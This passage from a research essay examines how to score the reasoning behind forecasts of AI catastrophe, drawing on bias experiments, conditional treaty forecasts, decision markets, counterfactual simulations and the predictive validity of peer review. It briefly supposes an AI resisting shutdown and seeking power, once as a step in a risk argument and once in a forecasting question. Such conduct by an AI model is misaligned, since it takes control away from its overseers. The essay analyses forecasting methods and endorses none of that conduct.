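None of the experiments on syllogisms and research reports involved AI, so the bias could be larger or smaller for arguments about AI catastrophe. A direct test could copy Mahoney's design. Researchers would choose rationales that discuss considerations on both sides and write two versions of each, one concluding that the risk of extinction is 0.1% and the other 10%. They would recruit equal numbers of sceptical and concerned judges and give each judge one version at random, without the author's name.

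Each rationale would also contain a planted mistake, such as a wrong multiplication or a source that contradicts the sentence citing it. Whether a judge found the mistake is less open to dispute than whether a rating was fair. Suppose the true gap in detection were half as large as Mahoney's, so that 37% of judges found the mistake in rationales that supported their view and 60% found it in rationales that opposed it. The study would then need about 140 judges, 70 per condition and 70 from each camp, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

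### What might make the marks fairer

The simplest remedy is to hide the forecast from judges. Some of Mahoney's reviewers received a manuscript with no results and rated its methods 3.4, compared with 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. This is what we would expect if hiding the results removed the bias, but the groups were too small to show it clearly. Hiding the forecast would be harder with rationales about AI, because a judge who reads that remote tribes would survive almost any attack can guess that the forecast is low. It also prevents judges from checking that the number matches the words, which has the largest weight in the EQM score. An organiser could give that check to someone else after the main marks are in.

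Averaging the ratings of judges from both camps can cancel out their biases. In the original death-penalty experiment, the average of supporters' and opponents' marks was −0.3 for the study that found deterrence and −0.95 for the other. That gap of 0.65 points compares with 3.1 among supporters alone and 1.8 in the opposite direction among opponents. In the repeat, the averaged gap was 0.2. This is good evidence for mixed panels, but the two camps need to be balanced. With three supporters for every opponent, the gap in the original experiment would have been 1.9. Even equal numbers leave some bias if one camp is more biased than the other, as the sceptics in Koehler's study may have been.

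Averaging is less useful when concerned and sceptical judges have different standards. If concerned judges give a theoretical argument nine out of ten and sceptical judges give it three, the average of six hides their disagreement, so the organiser should publish both marks. A high mark from judges who reject the argument's conclusion is particularly informative, because agreement with the conclusion cannot explain it.

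Another option is to have judges rate each step of an argument before they see where it leads. Evans and colleagues found very little belief bias when students seemed to reason from the premises to the conclusion, and much more when they focused on the conclusion. But the students chose how to approach each problem, so this doesn't show that making people start with the premises would help. Judges may also form a view too early. Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two studies of mock trials in which people interpreted new evidence in favor of whichever side they already thought was ahead. A judge who works out after two steps that the argument will arrive at 10% could interpret the remaining four in favor of that figure.

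An organiser can avoid this by giving each step to a different judge without saying which rationale it came from. One judge might see only the claim that an AI would resist being switched off, and another only the claim that it could make a pathogen. Someone would still have to read the whole argument to check that the steps fit together and that the forecaster had left out nothing important. That reader would be as open to bias as any other judge, but would decide only part of the mark.

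Finally, an organiser could require judges to summarise the other side's case before scoring, and have people from that side mark the summaries. This would exclude judges who don't understand the arguments they are scoring. The adversarial collaboration gives little reason to expect it to do more, since its participants could summarise each other's arguments and still disagreed by a factor of well over a hundred. The summaries would also need strict marking. In that collaboration, the concerned group began the summary of its own position with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. One reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of that position left the claim out.

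## Conditional forecasts whose condition never occurs

Suppose a government asks how likely an AI catastrophe is by 2100 if the major powers sign a treaty by 2030 that limits AI. If they don't sign one by then, nobody will ever learn whether the answer was accurate. The government still needs an answer because it has to decide whether to negotiate. The written reasoning therefore matters more here than for almost any other forecast.

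### What "if they sign" means

The question has two readings. A forecaster might estimate what share of the futures in which the powers sign contain a catastrophe. This is the conditional probability P(X | A), where X is the catastrophe and A is the treaty. Or the forecaster might estimate how the treaty itself would change the risk. Statisticians write this using P(X | do(A)), where "do" means that someone brings about the condition from outside.

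The two can point in opposite directions. The table divides 10,000 possible futures by whether alarming AI accidents occur before 2030 and whether the powers sign. All the numbers are invented.

| Alarming accidents | Treaty | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,600 | 12% | 192 |
| Yes | No | 400 | 24% | 96 |
| No | Yes | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| No | No | 7,600 | 4% | 304 |

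The treaty halves the risk whether or not there are accidents. Yet catastrophe occurs in 10% of the futures with a treaty (200 of 2,000) and 5% of those without one (400 of 8,000). Governments in this example mostly sign when accidents have frightened them, and AI is most dangerous in those futures. The accidents are a confounder because they affect both whether governments sign and the risk of catastrophe.

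To find the treaty's effect, we have to keep the chance of accidents at 20% whether or not there is a treaty:

with a treaty: 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 2% = 4%

without a treaty: 0.20 × 24% + 0.80 × 4% = 8%

Two forecasters who agree about everything in the table could answer 10% and 4%. An official who took the 10% as the treaty's effect would reject a policy that halves the risk. In a good rationale, the forecaster should therefore state which reading they used and how the treaty came about. Organisers can help by asking, as Karger and colleagues proposed, what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, since accidents would then have no time to prompt it.

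### What the arithmetic can check

A forecaster's probabilities for the two branches have to fit with the overall probability:

P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 6% chance overall, the treaty a 20% chance, and catastrophe without a treaty a 5% chance. The remaining number follows:

P(X | A) = (0.06 − 0.80 × 0.05) / 0.20 = 10%

If the forecaster had written 4% instead, the two branches would add up to 4.8% rather than 6%. A judge can find that mistake on the day of the forecast. The forecaster may just have confused the two readings, since 4% is the right answer to the causal question.

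As with other coherence rules, numbers that pass this check can still be badly wrong. Another forecaster could agree on the 6% and the 20%, then give catastrophe a 2% chance with a treaty and a 7% chance without one, since 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 7% = 6%. The 6% and the 20% are compatible with any chance of catastrophe from 0% to 30% if there is a treaty. If the powers don't sign, the outcome will eventually provide some evidence about whether 5% or 7% was the better forecast without a treaty, but no direct evidence about whether 10% or 2% was better with one.

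A forecaster's record on conditions that did occur is some evidence of skill, but that record depends partly on which conditions occurred. For example, the specialists' advantage in the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war, and would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022.

### What happens to incentives when a question is void

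An organiser can declare the treaty question void if the powers don't sign, so nobody gains or loses points on it. Honesty is still the best strategy for a forecaster who cannot affect whether the powers sign, but the forecaster has less reason to work hard. Research that would improve the expected Brier score by 0.010 on a question that was certain to count improves it by only 0.002 on one with a 20% chance of counting, and when the condition is almost impossible, a careless answer barely affects the expected score.

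Voiding causes a worse problem when the forecasts influence the decision. In a decision market, people forecast the results of each option, and officials use the forecasts to choose. Suppose the officials will choose the option with the lower forecast risk and pay each forecaster for improving on the current forecast's Brier score. The current forecasts are 5% with the treaty and 20% without it. A forecaster agrees with the 5% but believes the 20% should be 10%.

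If she reports this honestly, the officials sign the treaty, her correction to the other forecast is void, and she earns nothing. She could instead claim that the risk with the treaty is 30%. The officials would then reject the treaty, which by her own estimate would double the risk of catastrophe. Her false claim would be void, and she would expect to earn (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01 for her correction.

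Work on decision markets by Othman and Sandholm, and by Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder, concerns this problem. Honest forecasts need every option to have some chance of being chosen, and the payment has to allow for that chance:

payment = improvement in Brier score on the chosen option / probability of choosing it

If officials choose an option with probability q, the expected payment for it is q × (improvement / q), which equals the improvement whatever q is, so the forecaster can no longer gain by steering the choice. If the officials take the option with the lower forecast risk 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, her honest correction now earns 0.01 on average, even though they will probably sign the treaty. The lie costs her an average of (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625, so telling it leaves her with a net loss of 0.0525.

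A second benefit of the lottery is that the conditional and causal readings have the same answer if chance alone decides whether the powers sign, because accidents no longer affect the decision. In the table's example, both would be 4%.

A government is unlikely to let a lottery decide whether it joins a treaty on AI, particularly if the lottery has a 5% chance of choosing the option the government thinks is more dangerous. It could reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply the rare payments by 1,000. The forecasters would also have to wait until 2100 to be paid, and the payments might not restrain someone who cared more about the treaty than the money. The method suits a funder that makes hundreds of small grants, which could award a few at random and see the results within a year or two.

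### Judging an argument about the missing branch

Tetlock and Belkin (2020), in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics*, trace arguments about things that did not happen back at least two thousand years. They cite the Roman historian Tacitus, who claimed that Germanicus, had he lived to become emperor, would have won more military fame than Alexander the Great. Policy debates depend on similar claims. The subtitle of a lecture by Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes counterfactual history as "the elusive control groups in policy debates".

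Scholars have proposed various tests for such arguments. A judge who has to score a rationale about the treaty could make at least five checks:

- The condition should be definite. A treaty with inspections and limits on computing power might have a large effect, while a statement of shared principles might have none. A rationale that doesn't say which it means cannot justify any particular number.
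- As little else as possible should have to change. If the powers would sign only after decades of growing trust, that trust might reduce the risk by itself, and the argument would no longer be about the treaty.
- The steps should be compatible. A forecaster might write that fear of rivals makes governments race to build AI, then assume that the same governments would obey a treaty without inspections. The rationale needs to explain why the fear would stop mattering.
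- The argument should fit what happened in similar cases. Past arms-control treaties are an obvious comparison, and the forecaster should discuss those that governments broke as well as those they kept.
- The argument should predict something that people can observe. If limits on computing power would slow dangerous research, then laboratories with less computing power should already be making slower progress on it.

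The last check is the most useful because it links the branch that never occurred to facts about the actual world. But people can disagree about how much they can infer about a treaty from those facts. Two forecasters who gave the treaty branch 10% and 2% could both pass all five checks if one expected accidents to prompt the treaty and the other did not. Judges may also apply the checks more strictly to conclusions they reject, a form of the belief bias found when people evaluate other arguments.

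### Simulated worlds where both branches can occur

Researchers can run a computer simulation, change one thing and run it again. IARPA, the intelligence research agency that sponsored the ACE tournament, used this method in its FOCUS programme. The agency wanted to improve the lessons that analysts draw from past failures, because those lessons often depend on claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

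The news site Quartz described the first round, in which one of the simulations was Civilization V, a strategy game where civilisations build cities, fight wars and develop technologies. The computer played every side. In one case, participants received a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca had become the most powerful civilisation by turn 500. They had to predict what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers had rerun the game many times, so they knew how much difference the change made on average.

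Four teams took part. Good Judgment's team had 30 superforecasters, who answered about 100 questions over a year. The engineering firm Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and had them alternate between working alone and in groups. Charles River Analytics, a research firm, ran the third team. The fourth was a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts, who received no extra instruction in counterfactual forecasting.

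Good Judgment's team came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above the control group for accuracy. Raytheon BBN's team scored 0.37 standard deviations above the control group, and Charles River's scored about the same as it. The superforecasters won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other simulations, which included a fictional pandemic. Epidemiologists who also forecast the pandemic did badly, although they knew the type of model behind it.

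These results suggest that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to counterfactual questions. They don't show which habits of reasoning helped, because the teams differed in their members as well as their methods. Two superforecasters, for example, started very differently. Ezra Karger calculated base rates from 50 practice games before he read the report, while Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, first condensed it to about 200 words.

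A second FOCUS experiment comes closer to testing a reasoning score. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, put people into teams of three and gave each team 18 questions about simulated games. Participants studied the background and similar cases, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, and revised it after a discussion. The researchers tried ten ways of weighting the members' forecasts and compared each with an unweighted combination. A negative number means the weighting reduced the team's error.

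| Basis for the weights | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Earlier as well as final forecasts from each member | −0.0066 |
| How closely members followed the process | −0.0052 |
| How much they engaged verbally | −0.0047 |
| Words linked to dialectical thinking | −0.0041 |
| Tests of numeracy and reflective thinking | −0.0023 |
| Confidence in their own forecasts | −0.0009 |
| Performance in training | −0.0007 |
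| Confidence of members and their teammates | +0.0007 |
| Accuracy on factual outcomes | +0.0019 |
| Teammates' confidence in them | +0.0034 |

The weights based on process and on dialectical words (presumably words used to weigh opposing considerations) are the most like reasoning scores, and both improved the forecasts slightly. Weighting people by their accuracy on factual outcomes made the forecasts slightly worse, which is weak evidence against judging someone's counterfactual forecasts by their record on factual ones. But all the differences are tiny, and Widmer and colleagues report no margins of error. They also measured the accuracy of teams, so the results don't show how well the quality of one rationale predicts the accuracy of its forecast.

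Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, and let the computer play on. In the first pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the second they added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine language models forecast the game's future with and without being told of the change. On average, every model's forecasts were closer to the outcome of the altered game when the model knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 in the first pilot and 0.013 to 0.062 in the second.

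That is a fairly weak test, since a model could pass it by adjusting its forecast slightly in the right direction. A control test with one model, Claude Opus 4.5, is harder to interpret. The model's Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, but rose to 0.360 with the change to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But the higher score means the model's forecasts were much less accurate, so the test doesn't show that it responded well.

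Neither pilot scored the models' reasoning, but researchers could add this with little extra work. They would ask forecasters to write a rationale before the games continued, score it with the EQMs, and check whether the score predicted accuracy as well in the altered games as in the originals. They could also compare games in which a civilisation chose to become a republic with games in which the researchers imposed the change. The first set would give the conditional answer and the second the causal one. A useful reasoning score should penalise rationales that confuse the two answers.

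Even a clear success would leave doubts about real treaties. The games have fixed rules, and the computer-controlled rivals in Freeciv follow set instructions, whereas human governments can invent new strategies and change or break the rules. Participants in FOCUS could also run 50 practice games to learn what usually happens, but forecasters can't watch advanced AI develop many times over. A simulation can show whether people reason well about a world whose workings they can partly learn, but forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about how the world works.

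### Choosing conditions worth asking about

Researchers can also choose conditions that will resolve sooner and ought to change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such conditions for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In a conditional tree, each point is a possible event, and each link shows how much that event would change the probability of what follows.

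The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most interviews traced one path towards extinction through increasingly strong warning signs, often dated 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned these signs into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers cut the list to 13 for a longer survey. The survey software prompted people to revise any answer that broke the coherence limit, which was 30% in the treaty example.

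The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability of extinction. A dramatic event scores poorly if the forecaster thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Several formulas can express this. One uses the expected Brier score, and the treaty example shows how it works. Before anyone knows whether the powers will sign, a forecast of 6% has an expected score of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Once they know, the forecast becomes 10% or 5%, and the expected score falls to

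0.20 × (0.10 × 0.90) + 0.80 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0560

The answer would therefore remove 0.0004 / 0.0564, or about 0.7%, of the uncertainty about a catastrophe.

The best question in the study asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. The superforecasters expected the answer to resolve an average of 6.3% of their uncertainty. The second-best question, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take important rights or freedoms from a large part of some country's population by 2030. For example, it would resolve as "yes" if the AI systems kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

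Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's own were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Most of the platform questions were not written to be informative about extinction, so they were easy to outperform. The ratings also came from only eight people, all of whom had taken part in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Even so, if the best question would resolve only 6% of a sceptic's uncertainty, no single warning sign is likely to settle the disagreement.

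McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a conditional tree to be causal, so a condition can be informative without being something a government should try to cause or prevent. In the treaty example, signing indicates danger even though it makes the world safer. Officials who used such a tree as a list of things to prevent could end up opposing the treaty.

The more important branch usually doesn't occur. A treaty would move the forecast from 6% to 10% but has only a 20% chance of happening, while the absence of one would move the forecast only to 5%. If most of the warning signs in the study never appear, researchers will learn how people update on reassuring news, but not whether they would have reacted sensibly to alarming news.

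The study's questions begin to resolve in 2030, so it is too early to count the conditions that did not occur. Some could be met sooner, but only if events satisfy the exact criteria. One question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system because it has sought power, for example by hacking or acquiring resources. The effort must cost more than $5 million, so a frightening incident that cost less to stop would not count.

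In August 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees*, a public series on extinction and four of the most informative warning signs, with a pair of conditional forecasts for each sign. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve, whether forecasters change their views by as much as they expected to. Someone who said that a warning sign would raise their forecast from 1% to 5%, but left it at 1% when the sign appeared, would need to explain why. The rationale they wrote beforehand would help show whether they had learned something new or had just found a reason not to change their forecast.

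## Evidence from peer review, medical evidence grades and intelligence analysis

In several professions, experts rate work before anyone knows how it will turn out. Scientists score research proposals, reviewers choose papers for conferences, and assessors mark intelligence reports. The outcome is often known a few years later, so researchers can measure predictive validity, or how well the early score predicts the outcome. A panel's score for a proposal is a lot like a reasoning score for a forecast's rationale, except that the outcomes of many proposals are already known.

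### What grant scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score grant applications, and the NIH turns each score into a percentile. Lower is better, so a 5 puts an application in the top 5% of those its panel reviewed. The NIH mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined 102,740 projects funded between 1980 and 2008 with percentile scores of 20 or better. It counted the papers each project produced within five years and the citations those papers had received by the end of 2013. The correlation between score and citations was only about 0.09. Given one project from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score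 would identify the more-cited project 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 projects with the best possible score, 17% received no citations.

The data came from an analysis published a year earlier, which some people took as vindicating peer review. It covered 137,215 funded projects, including those that scored worse than 20. A score one standard deviation (about ten points) worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after adjusting for the applicants' publications, experience and institutions, so the panels were not just rewarding successful people.

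The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each additional point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so ten points went with 96 fewer. That is a large difference compared with the average of 291 citations per project in the full dataset. But the standard deviation was 574, about six times the difference, so the score is a poor guide to any one project. An average gain of 96 citations per project matters to a funder that supports a thousand projects, but the score gives little help to someone choosing between two proposals.

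Fang and colleagues also cite two smaller studies that found no correlation. One covered just over 400 grants, so it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.09, which takes about 1,000 grants to detect. The other, by Danthi and colleagues in 2014, covered 1,492 grants for heart, lung and blood research and adjusted for many other variables. It probably would have detected a correlation of that size, which suggests that the relationship was weaker in that field or that the adjustments removed part of it.

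### What happens when only funded projects count

All these studies leave out the applications that the NIH rejected. This matters because a correlation shrinks when the scores in the sample are close together, a problem called range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, then

correlation among funded projects = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among all applications and u is the standard deviation of the funded projects' scores divided by that of all scores. Suppose r is 0.50 and the spread shrinks to 40% of its full size. The correlation among funded projects is then

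0.50 × 0.40 / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20 / 0.889 = 0.225

If applicants' scores followed a bell curve, funding only the top tenth would narrow the spread by about this much. A score that was fairly useful for choosing among all applicants would then look nearly useless in a study of those funded.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives a real example, a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for applicants to pilot training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course, but only 0.18 among the top 13% of applicants. The formula predicts about 0.34 for that group, so simple range restriction does not account for the whole drop. One possible reason is that the outcome was pass or fail, and few of the best applicants may have failed.

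Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of how well NIH scores would predict citations among all applications, but the estimate depends on the scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth has 47% of the full spread, and a correlation of 0.09 becomes about 0.19. On the percentile scale, the top fifth has 20% of the full spread, and the same correlation becomes about 0.4. Both estimates assume that the pattern among funded projects continues among rejected ones. Nobody can check this because most of the rejected projects never received the money, which is a milder version of the validation gap in forecasting.

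Even the funded projects are an unusual sample. Lindner and Nakamura studied 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded about 95% of those in the top ten percentiles, but only about 3% of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles. About 15% of the funded projects received money ahead of applications with better scores. NIH staff chose these projects because they saw other merits in them, and often negotiated improvements before funding them. A funded project with a poor score is therefore likely to be better than its score suggests, which makes the scores look less accurate than they are. In the larger dataset, among the 1% of projects that scored worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations.

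An office that screened memos by their reasoning scores could make the same mistake. Suppose officials kept a few low-scoring memos because they knew the writers were good. If they later tested the score on only the memos they had kept, they would underestimate how useful the score was.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of success. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists cite papers that help them make a case, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant results showing little or no effect. A panel that favoured careful, unexciting work would therefore score poorly on this measure. A weak correlation between a panel's ratings and later citations could mean that the panel judged badly or that citations are a poor measure of scientific value.

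A better test would fund some projects at random across the whole range of scores. Fang and colleagues suggest a less drastic option, a lottery among the top 20% of proposals. This would prevent staff choices from distorting the results within that group, but would not show how well panels reject bad proposals.

### When two committees judge the same paper

A score cannot predict much if it depends heavily on who gives it. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of the submitted papers to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that, as in 2014, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

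How bad this is depends on the acceptance rate. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees choosing at random would share only a quarter of their lists, so 75% would change. Under the same normal approximation as before, we would expect a 50% change if the committees' scores had a correlation of about 0.53. Either committee's scores could then have a correlation of at most √0.53, or 0.73, with any later measure of quality. Disagreement on this scale would weaken a score, but the score could still be useful.

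In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence used a simulation to trace the inconsistency to subjectivity in reviewers' scores. Adding reviewers would make the average score more consistent, but an average of subjective opinions might still be a poor guide to which papers prove important. Cortes and Lawrence would keep some judgment in the process, and suggest giving the chairs more flexibility to guide the conference.

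Conferences have one advantage over funders for this kind of research, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, along with their citations. Finding out how well a screening score works requires keeping this kind of record for rejected rationales as well as chosen ones.

### Grades for medical evidence

Doctors often have to act before the evidence is complete, so reviewers of medical research grade how certain it is. The most relevant system here is GRADE, which stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation. *Comparative efficacy of unilateral biportal endoscopy and micro-endoscopic discectomy*, a review of two kinds of spinal surgery, explains its four grades:

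- High means that more research is very unlikely to alter confidence in the estimated effect.
- Moderate means that more research will probably have an important impact on confidence and may change the estimate.
- Low means that more research will very probably have such an impact and is likely to change the estimate.
- Very low means that any estimate is very uncertain.

Reviewers lower the grade if the studies are flawed, have conflicting or imprecise results, address a somewhat different question, or seem to be a biased selection. They can raise it if the effect is large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

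The top three grades are forecasts about future research. Researchers could test them by waiting for new trials and counting how often the estimate changed by more than a set amount. But they would first have to assign numbers to "likely" and "very unlikely", as they would for old forecasts that used words instead of probabilities.

Such a test could easily make the grades look more reliable than they are. Say an estimate from 10,000 patients gets a high grade and one from 500 patients gets a low grade, partly because it is less precise, and then a new trial with 500 patients appears for each. If researchers weight the results by number of patients, the new trial makes up about 5% (500 / 10,500) of the first updated estimate and 50% of the second. The first estimate will barely change even if the new trial contradicts it. The grades would pass the test, but mainly because new data have little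 effect on estimates from large samples. A stricter test would compare the old estimate with the new trials alone.

GRADE would help little in choosing between forecasts of AI catastrophe, because it rates a body of evidence and not a person's reasoning about it. Two forecasters who read the same evidence and reached 0.5% and 20% would get the same grade. Every forecast would probably get the lowest grade, since almost all the evidence about extinction from AI comes from different situations, such as the behaviour of today's systems or the fate of other species. Printing the grade beside both numbers would still be a useful warning that the evidence is weak.

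### Predicting which findings replicate

A scientific finding replicates if researchers test the same claim on new data and get a similar result. Replication is a better outcome than citations for testing experts' judgment, because it depends on whether the claim holds up rather than whether people found it useful. DARPA, a US defence research agency, funded a programme called SCORE to test whether people or software could predict replication. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme took claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers tried to replicate 164 of the papers and succeeded with 49% of them.

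One of the teams, repliCATS, used structured groups in which each person read a paper and privately estimated the chance that its claim would replicate, giving a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and reasons. The members then saw one another's answers, discussed them and made a second private estimate. The organisers combined the results. A rival team, Replication Markets, had people trade contracts whose value depended on whether a claim replicated.

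*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, each team's forecasts would give the one that replicated the higher chance 76% of the time. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 points. An earlier test of the repliCATS method, reported in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, gave 94% on the same measure, so first results in this field deserve some caution.

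In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would replicate. The researchers then tried to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51. This probably overstates how well the market would have done on all 41, because choosing mostly the highest and lowest prices widens their spread, which raises the correlation. For another project with 28 replications, Dreber (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for a survey.

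Experts did worse on unfamiliar research. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes a test of the repliCATS method on papers posted early in the pandemic, before peer review. Of 29 claims with good replications, 19 held up. Experienced research evaluators classified 61% of the claims correctly, and beginners 69%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time.

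On average, the experienced group expected 64.8% of the claims to replicate, and 65.5% did. But their forecasts for individual claims had a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes, and the beginners' had a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The two groups' judgments correlated much more strongly with each other (0.48 across all 100 claims in the study) than with the outcomes. This is a good reason not to treat agreement among judges as a sign that they are right.

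The table puts these results on one scale. The SCORE numbers come directly from the study, and the rest are converted from correlations, assuming normal distributions.

| Judges | What they judged | Replications | Chance of favouring the claim that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision market | Online experiments | 26 | 80% |
| Structured groups | Published papers in SCORE | 37 | 76% |
| Prediction market | Published papers in SCORE | 37 | 76% |
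| Prediction market | Dreber's set of studies | 28 | 75% |
| Survey | Dreber's set of studies | 28 | 65% |
| Structured groups, experienced | COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 65% |
| Structured groups, beginners | COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 61% |

All of these are higher than 56%, the rate at which the EQMs would pick the better of two forecasts, but the comparison is unfair to the EQMs. The judges in these studies estimate directly whether a claim is true, using everything they know, while a reasoning score rates how well someone else argued for a number. Luck also affects the result of a large replication less than it affects a single Brier score.

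Replication isn't a perfect standard either. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 definitions of success to the SCORE replications and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Replication is also only weakly related to other measures of quality. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* found that predictions by people and machines had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication, and that whether a claim replicated was only modestly related to whether its original analysis could be repeated.

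The repliCATS data could be used to test reasoning scores more directly. The group kept participants' typed reasons as well as their probabilities, and *repliCATS-SCORE* describes a dataset with judgments on 4,000 claims. Researchers could score the reasons with the EQMs and see whether people with higher scores gave better forecasts for the claims that others have since tried to replicate. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which found that discussion made predictions more accurate, suggests using successful reasoning strategies in future rubrics. That would repeat the circularity problem unless someone then tested the rubric on new claims.

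### Marking intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have an official standard for good reasoning. They adopted it after they failed to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, Congress required common standards, which the Director of National Intelligence set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

The directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, free of political influence and based on good "tradecraft", which has nine elements. An analyst should:

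- describe the quality of the sources
- explain the uncertainty in the main judgments
- separate information from assumptions
- consider alternatives
- show why the analysis matters to the reader
- argue clearly and logically
- explain any change from earlier judgments
- make accurate judgments
- use helpful visual material

Assessors applying ICD 203 cannot know whether a judgment is accurate when they read it, so for the accuracy item they instead mark whether the judgment is unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. ICD 203 scores are therefore, in effect, scores for reasoning.

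In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people apply the standards consistently. Fifteen people with postgraduate training, mostly in the humanities, marked 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They first spent two hours practising and agreeing on what the criteria meant. The researchers left out the item on changes from earlier judgments because the invented problems had no history.

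They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when raters' marks have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for the average of 15. The item on visual material caused much of the disagreement. Dropping it raised the correlation for three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. An organiser with a small budget should therefore look for items that cause disagreement before hiring more judges.

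Better agreement between raters makes it easier to detect a link between their scores and the accuracy of the reports. Suppose the correlation would be 0.30 if the scores were perfectly consistent. The measured correlation would be about 0.30 × √0.37 = 0.18 with one rater and about 0.30 × √0.61 = 0.23 with three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an agency would need about 235 reports with known outcomes if it used one rater and 140 if it used three. Three raters make sense when such reports are scarce, although they would have to do more marking in total (420 sets of marks instead of 235).

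Marcoci and colleagues did not run such a test. They regard the link between good marks and accurate predictions as a separate question, and mention critics who doubt that following the standards improves estimates. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a paper in which David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argue that intelligence agencies should test their advice to analysts scientifically. Until agencies do so, an ICD 203 score can show that a report follows the rules, but it gives officials no good reason to place more trust in the report's probabilities.

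### Whether scores are better at finding the worst or the best

When applied to forecasting rationales, the EQMs are much better at finding bad forecasts than at ranking good ones. The evidence from peer review, medical evidence grades and intelligence analysis doesn't support extending this to expert judgment in general, so organisers can't assume that any sensible rubric will work for screening.

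Fang and colleagues describe general agreement that grant panels can recognise seriously flawed applications. But the measured results come from funded projects. In the larger NIH dataset, differences in score mattered most among the best-rated projects, which were also more likely to produce papers in the most-cited 0.1%. There was no evidence that better scores helped the NIH avoid rarely cited papers. However, panels usually reject about half of applications without a full discussion, so the worst were already excluded from these results.

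Scores that predict whether claims will replicate seem to identify those that will about as well as those that won't. The Center for Open Science ran a public competition from 2025 for software that makes these predictions. In the second round, 55% of all the claims replicated. The rate was 23 points higher (78%) among the fifth of claims that the software rated highest, and 22 points lower (33%) among the fifth it rated lowest.

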